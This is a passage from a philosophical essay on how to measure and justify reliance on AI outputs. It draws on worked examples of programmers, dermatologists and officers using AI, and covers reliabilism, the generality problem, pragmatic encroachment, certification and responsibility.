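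Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a programmer never rejects its right answers. In January she repairs 20% of its errors, so she is right 92% of the time. By June she has learned where it tends to go wrong and repairs 60% of them, which brings her to 96%. If she then gets out of practice at finding bugs herself and repairs only 10% by December, she drops to 91%. A figure for the whole year would overstate how reliable she is in December, but one for December alone would be based on about 100 cases.

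A better model may lead her to test less, as in the earlier example. An update can also reduce the share of errors she repairs even if she tests as carefully as before, because the remaining errors may be subtler. If the developer releases a version in June that is right 95% of the time, and she can repair only 20% of its errors, she is right 96% of the time, the same as before the update.

The world can change even if the model and the user don't. Buijsman mentions fraud-detection systems that treated sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious. Such purchases stopped being a good sign of fraud when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want institutions to keep monitoring human-AI interactions, document updates and specify what should trigger a new validation. This is sensible, but each new validation needs a new set of cases.

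### Telling users how reliable they are

Another difficulty with measuring joint reliability is that users may change their behavior when they learn the result. A programmer who hears that she and the model are right 98% of the time may check its work less. If she does, the figure that was accurate when the company measured it will be too high.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the programmer repairs all its errors if she hears that the pair's reliability is 90%, none if she hears 100%, and a proportional share in between. If the company tells her 98%, she repairs 20% of the errors and the true figure becomes 92%. If it tells her 92%, she repairs 80% of them and the true figure becomes 98%. Only 95% remains true once she has heard it. If the company told her last quarter's result every quarter, starting with 98%, its reports would alternate between 98% and 92% and always be wrong.

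Real people won't react so neatly, and some will ignore the number. A benchmark score for the model alone is more stable, because the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts don't depend on whether the programmer has read the score. The company could withhold her joint figure, but then she couldn't use it to decide how much to check. She may also be more careful during the measurement because she knows someone is checking her work.

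Her beliefs can still be justified, since a reliabilist doesn't require her to know the rate. This is mainly a problem if she wants to defend a belief by pointing to her record.

### Whether every theory has the problem

People do defend beliefs in that way, and reliabilists aren't the only ones who think they are sometimes entitled to. Bishop (2009) bases a reply to the generality problem on this in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*. In Bishop's example, a doctor named Sandra has to judge whether a heart attack patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a decision tree that takes at most three questions, about blood pressure, age and an abnormally fast heart rhythm. She knows that the tree is more reliable than doctors at this task, and it classifies her patient as low risk.

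Bishop argues that any plausible theory has to count Sandra's belief as justified, partly because she knows the tree is reliable. But her reasoning also belongs to countless other types, some of them unreliable, so every theory has to explain why the tree's success rate is the relevant one.

It isn't enough that Sandra chose the tree and knows its record. Bishop also imagines Paula, who does a few thousand simple sums between noon and 4:55 and then spends five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends them by pointing out that nearly all the beliefs she forms between noon and five are true. Paula has chosen a type and knows it is reliable, but her beliefs about the future are still unjustified.

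Comesaña's related reply is that rival theories that base justification on evidence face much the same problem, since they must explain what it is for a belief to rest on one piece of evidence rather than another. *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?* (2015) distinguishes the claim that those theories share the problem from the claim that reliabilists can borrow their solution to it.

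Goldman questions whether we need to identify a unique type. Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots with roughly the same technique each time. He can tell that she has a fairly reliable way of shooting even if he can't describe it in detail. Similarly, a manager who sees that a programmer's fixes nearly always work can conclude that she is doing something right. But a manager who has only seen fixes she made in the morning can't conclude that she does the same thing at midnight.

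If Bishop is right, the generality problem gives us no reason to prefer a rival theory to reliabilism. That is a good defence of reliabilism, but it doesn't help us choose among 90%, 82%, 94% and 71% for the programmer. Sandra's case is also easier than the programmer's, because Sandra has a policy of following the tree. As long as she reads the chart correctly, the tree's success rate is also hers. If she started to overrule it whenever a patient looked unwell, she would be using a different method, and she could no longer judge from the tree's record how often she was right.

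## Whose reliance is being judged

Sandra has to decide whether to follow the decision tree, and her patient has to decide whether to believe Sandra. Some of the disagreement about which process has to be reliable may arise because people who rely on an AI directly and people who rely on it through someone else need different success rates.

### The patient and the doctor

Ferrario and colleagues describe an experienced dermatologist who uses an AI system to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. The dermatologist pays attention to signs that the system is uncertain, reviews cases where the two disagree and consults colleagues about difficult ones. The clinic regularly compares the accuracy of the AI, its dermatologists, and dermatologists working with the AI.

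Suppose such an audit covers 1,000 lesions. The AI gets 900 right, and the dermatologist, working alone, gets 850 right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 765 lesions and both are wrong on 15. They disagree on the other 220, where the AI is right 135 times and the dermatologist 85 times. After a second look, the dermatologist settles 165 of these disagreements correctly, so the pair gets 930 lesions right, or 93%.

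A patient who hears only the final verdict should use the 93% rather than either party's separate record, because the patient never sees the AI's output and has no chance to reject it.

The dermatologist can't use that figure to settle a disagreement with the AI. It averages the 98% accuracy when the two agree with the final verdict's accuracy of only 75% when they disagree. The dermatologist needs to know that the AI is right in about 61% of disagreements (135 out of 220), and needs some idea of which ones. Without any idea of which ones, the best policy is to follow the AI every time.

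Ferrario and colleagues' definitions separate the two people in the same way, but for someone who accepts the AI's output directly, the definitions require only that the AI be reliable for the task. This requirement is too simple for the dermatologist, because the AI is right in 90% of all cases but only 61% of those where a competent doctor disagrees with it.

Giving each person a different figure settles many practical disputes, but not what justifies the dermatologist's own belief. If the dermatologist concludes that a lesion is benign, a defender of the joint view will judge that belief by the success rate of the dermatologist and the AI together, while a process individualist will judge it by the dermatologist's thinking. The two can still agree about what to tell the patient.

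### Jack and Lloyd

The figures differ even more when the AI is poor. Jack, the mathematics student, uses a language model that we supposed is right 40% of the time, and his checking raises their joint reliability to 86%. His classmate Lloyd copies Jack's answers, so he is also right 86% of the time. Lloyd doesn't need to know how good the model is, or even that Jack used one.

Jack can't reason the same way. The 86% accuracy he and the model reach together depends on his checking its solutions. If he accepted the next solution unread because they are usually right, he would be relying on a process that is right 40% of the time.

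Lloyd's position is a little weaker than it looks, because Jack built his good record on his own exercises, while trying to learn. If Jack is helping a friend just before a deadline and leaves half the answers unchecked, Lloyd will be right only 63% of the time, though the answers may look just as neat.

Ferrario and colleagues think Lloyd would have better reasons to accept the answers if someone had tested the model extensively on mathematics. If Jack always checked the answers, Lloyd would learn little from such tests that he couldn't learn from Jack's record. The tests would be more useful on an evening when Jack is in a hurry and passes on the model's answers unchecked, because Lloyd could learn from them how accurate those answers are likely to be.

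### Deciding what to accept

A manager who knows that a programmer accepts every diagnosis can use that fact to predict how often the programmer will be right. But the programmer can't use it to decide whether to accept the next diagnosis, because her policy is what she is deciding about, and having that policy gives her no reason to follow it.

She can treat her abilities as more or less fixed. Suppose a colleague plants errors in the model's answers, and she catches 12 out of 20 when she runs tests but 2 out of 20 when she only reads the reply. These results are useful evidence of what a test would achieve, but they don't determine whether she will run one. Together with the model's record on similar bugs and the time a test takes, they give her most of what she needs to decide.

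Over a longer period, people can take their own habits as given and plan around them. If a programmer knows in the morning that she will accept any change the AI suggests at midnight, she can set up her project to block changes that fail the tests. She is then planning around her own later behavior, much as a manager would plan around an employee's.

None of this refutes the joint view as an account of justification. sotto voce points out that reliabilism is a theory of what makes a belief justified, not a guide to practice. A process that is right 86% of the time can justify Jack's belief, even though he would have gone wrong by consulting that figure instead of checking.

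If the programmer learns that she over-trusts the model, she has a reason to change her policy. It is less obvious what she should do about the beliefs she already has. Suppose she has reviewed 200 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time. She never rejects a right answer, and she thought she was catching 80% of the wrong ones. If so, she accepted 180 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and about 98% of what she accepted was right. If she was really catching only 10% of the wrong ones, she accepted 18 of them, and about 91% of what she accepted was right.

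She should therefore be less confident in each of those diagnoses, but she has no reason to abandon them all. If 85% is enough for justification, they are still justified. She has mainly lost her reason for thinking that her own review made them safer.

It would be worse to learn that the model is right only 60% of the time in the language she uses, because that is evidence against the source of her beliefs, much like the parents' testimony against Jones's memories. She would be wrong to keep those beliefs without checking them. A warning that she trusts a model too much could be about her checking or about the model, so she should ask which.

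She can also go back and test all 198 diagnoses she accepted, which would take 16.5 hours at five minutes each. If the tests exposed all 18 errors, finding each one would take an average of 55 minutes, which is worthwhile if an undiscovered error wastes two hours. She could skip fixes that other people have since tested thoroughly, because her belief in them no longer depends on her original review.

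Some people can't respond to a warning. sotto voce's *Testimony Without a Testifier* discusses Jennifer Lackey's example of Bill, who trusts Jill compulsively and would believe her whatever the evidence against her. Lackey holds that Bill doesn't gain knowledge from Jill even when her testimony is reliable. sotto voce suggests that many AI users are closer to Bill than we would like, because they lack the expertise to do anything but trust the AI, even though they aren't psychologically compelled to.

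On an ordinary day, a programmer like Bill has the same joint reliability as one who accepts everything until someone warns her. But if a bad update reduces the model's accuracy from 90% to 40% and the developer announces it, only the second programmer will stop. Reliabilists who think this difference matters even before such an update have to count situations with warnings when they measure reliability. Goldman's condition about other available processes won't help them much, because someone who is incapable of doubt doesn't have a more cautious process available.

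### How reliable is reliable enough

A patient may accept a 93% success rate for a harmless rash but not for a possible cancer. Schmidt and Blatt argue that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. It must at least produce more true beliefs than false ones. Medical diagnosis requires a much higher rate and may also need separate limits for false alarms and missed cases.

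They illustrate this with a well-known pair of cases. On a Friday, you drive to the bank to deposit a cheque, see long queues and remember that the bank is open on Saturdays. You go home, planning to return the next day, when the bank will in fact be open. You seem to know that it will be open if missing the deposit would only mean a small fine, but if missing it would be disastrous, it seems that you don't know and ought to check whether the hours have changed. Your memory is equally good in both cases. Philosophers call this effect of practical stakes on knowledge or justification "pragmatic encroachment".

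Purists deny any such effect, and Schmidt and Blatt make their conclusion conditional on the purists being wrong. One reason to side with the purists is that people can change the stakes without learning anything. If the programmer makes a backup, a bad fix will do less harm. It would be strange if this helped justify her belief that the bug is on line 47, since the backup has nothing to do with where the bug is.

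Third parties add to the problems of pragmatic encroachment. A patient, a doctor and an insurer can all believe the same diagnosis on the same evidence but have very different amounts to lose. If each person's stakes set the standard, the insurer's belief might be justified while the patient's is not. Schmidt and Blatt can avoid this by setting one standard for each use of a system, as they mostly do, but they give up part of the intuition about the bank, which depended on what a particular person stood to lose.

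Purists can say the intuition is about action rather than belief. Someone writing a game for fun might reasonably skip a test that someone programming an insulin pump should run, even though the diagnosis is equally likely to be right for both. Relying on an output includes acting on it, so stakes affect whether reliance is warranted, whichever side is right about belief.

Higher stakes can also call for better evidence that a process is reliable. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that researchers need to validate a model to higher standards, and be more open about how it makes inferences, when a mistaken conclusion carries greater risk. The amount of testing needed can grow quickly. If a process makes no errors in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, so it takes about 30 flawless trials to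 support a success rate of 90%, 300 for 99% and 3,000 for 99.9%. Each trial of a joint process also takes up a user's time.

Paul Humphreys goes further, arguing that a single grave error can be enough to stop us calling an algorithm reliable, however rare such errors are. Durán discusses this using the example of a face-recognition system that nearly always identifies the right suspect but once implicates an innocent person, and proposes running the system again under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, it is probably systematic, and people should find out which of their reasons for trusting the system was at fault. If it was a random malfunction, they were unlucky and can still consider the system reliable.

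This test works less well for language models, which can give different answers to the same prompt in normal operation. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 50 runs, a second run will usually look fine even though the model's tendency to give that answer persists.

Durán also points out that forensic experts usually have other evidence, such as DNA, to guard against an algorithm's mistakes. Courts run a greater risk when they rely on the algorithm without that evidence. So an error rate that is acceptable in one investigation may be unacceptable in another that uses the same software, which is a good reason to set the standard for the whole process.

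### Certifying the robot and the officer

Very few patients could test their doctor in 300 trials. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most people have to rely on certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards. Experts monitor these certifiers, but their monitoring depends on free speech, so Schmidt and Blatt expect trust in certifiers to be reasonable mainly in liberal democracies.

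Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a "construction model" from the developers. It sets out the main design choices, the system's parts and how they interact, the problems the developers foresee in use and what they have done about them. This is much less than a full explanation of how the system reaches each result, but it gives certifiers an idea of where errors might come from. Certifiers may also need something like clinical trials to observe people using the system.

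The radiation-mapping robot shows why the users have to be examined. Its map can miss radiation that doesn't come from solid objects, and gamma rays can mask alpha or beta radiation. Officers need to know these limits even when the map is working as designed.

Suppose officers use the map to judge whether each of 1,000 rooms is safe. In 950 rooms the only possible danger is a solid source, and the map is correct for 99% of them. The other 50 are contaminated in ways the map can't show. Officers who rely only on the map judge 94% of the rooms correctly. Trained officers also recognise 45 of the 50 contaminated rooms from other signs, such as spilled chemicals, which raises their accuracy to 98.5%. If the police require 98%, only the trained officers meet the standard, though a certificate for the map's performance on solid sources would list 99% for both groups.

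The officer's commander, who may have to send people into the room, is in much the same position as Lloyd. The commander needs to know how often trained officers with this robot are right, and a certificate covering both the officers and the robot can supply that. The officer also needs to know which rooms to be suspicious of, which she can't learn from a percentage. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want detailed user training to be certified, and add that even the officer will usually need certifiers to justify her trust in the robot.

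Certification can raise reliability as well as measure it, because developers and trainers have to correct the faults that certifiers find. But a certificate for "trained officers" describes a group, so a commander who knows that a particular officer has been awake all night has relevant information that the certificate leaves out.

### Whether warrant passes along the chain

The commander trusts the certifier, the certifier relies on tests and experts, and the experts rely on established theory. Good reasons at one end of such a chain may not automatically become good reasons at the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a version of the view that reasons do carry over, from Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms, who hold that scientists can rely on a simulation because warrant passes to it from its builders, its methods and the mathematics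 behind it.

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object that we don't even treat human mathematicians this way. The rules of arithmetic are beyond doubt, but that is no reason to believe that a particular person adds well. We judge the person by their own record. Similarly, experts can use sound methods and still build a bad simulation, so we have to test the simulation itself before trusting it.

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) presents this as a challenge to the view, along with the related question of which properties entitle a system to credit for being reliable. For example, an excellent team of developers may deserve credit that their latest product doesn't. This kind of credit is different from the credit that virtue reliabilists think a person must deserve to have knowledge.

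Ferrario and colleagues reply that claims of reliability need support from many kinds of indicator, which institutions can report in a checklist and other people can dispute. This is a good reply if the indicators are evidence. A developer's reputation is some evidence that a system works, just as a candidate's degree is some evidence that they can do the job, even if the developer's reliability doesn't transfer to the system. But a long checklist of indirect indicators can't replace a record of results.

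The objection also applies to the parts of a joint process. A certified map and a well-trained officer may still do badly together if they tend to miss the same dangers. This is a reason to assess them as a pair, as Schmidt and Blatt recommend.

Alvarado's other challenges concern errors. Durán and Formanek hoped to establish a system's reliability mostly without following its inner workings. Alvarado argues that people who assess a technical device also need to know where its errors come from and what they are like, and that opacity matters most when someone is trying to find out how the device fails. Ferrario and colleagues treat access to a system's inner workings as one, often optional, part of the case for its reliability. To make failures detectable, they rely on monitoring, procedures for referring difficult cases to others, and control of updates.

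Each side seems right about a different person. The commander can manage with a success rate and a working monitoring system. The officer has to decide whether to believe this map of this room, and knowing that the instrument was built to detect solid sources helps a great deal with that. Schmidt and Blatt concede this point to Alvarado with their construction model.

Symons and Jack Horner also question success rates themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their argument that software errors aren't distributed randomly, so ordinary statistics may fail to describe them, and that nobody can test every path through a large program. Extending a success rate to new kinds of input is therefore dangerous. The problem is smaller if testers randomly sample the cases that users actually bring, because the sample then estimates how often the system is right in that kind of use,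 regardless of how errors are distributed within the software.

### Causes and responsibility

Whether we judge the model alone or the human-AI pair can also affect whom people blame. If a user's over-trust counts against the pair, a company whose product invites over-trust may blame the user. If only the model counts, a user who ignored obvious warnings may blame the model. In both cases, they are confusing what made the process unreliable with who was responsible for it.

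Suppose that users of a coding assistant accept 100 wrong fixes. The users would have caught 60 if they had run the tests, and 50 if the company had made the assistant say when it was guessing. These add up to more than 100 because either change would have prevented some of the same errors. Both the users' habits and the product's design caused the failures, and we can't calculate each side's share of the blame from these figures.

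Responsibility depends on other things, such as what each side knew, what it could have done and what it had promised. The company may be able to see that thousands of users skip the tests, while each user knows only her own habits. But a user may know something the company doesn't, such as that the code will control an insulin pump. sotto voce observes that confident answers encourage people to accept them confidently, especially people who lack the expertise to check them. A company that sells to such people and tells them they needn't check has less excuse than one that sells to engineers and warns them to test everything.

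People can also cause a failure without being to blame for it. For example, the programmer who unknowingly received a damaged version of a model did nothing wrong by accepting its answers as usual. Someone who skips a required safety test on the pump, however, deserves blame for carelessness even if the fix turns out to be right.

When a human expert makes a mistake, the patient can demand reasons and hold the expert to account. sotto voce argues that this isn't possible with AI outputs, because the model can't bear responsibility for the claim about line 47 and its developers never made that particular claim. But people decided to sell the model, to adopt it and to let its output through without testing it, and they can answer for those decisions.

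How an institution assigns responsibility also affects how reliable the pair will be. Ferrario and colleagues list accountability for the outcome and incentives for critical thinking among the signs of a reliable interaction. Suppose the clinic disciplined dermatologists who wrongly overruled the AI but never those who wrongly followed it. The dermatologist in the audit would then have good reason to side with the AI in all 220 disagreements, and doing so would lower the pair's success rate from 93% to 90%.
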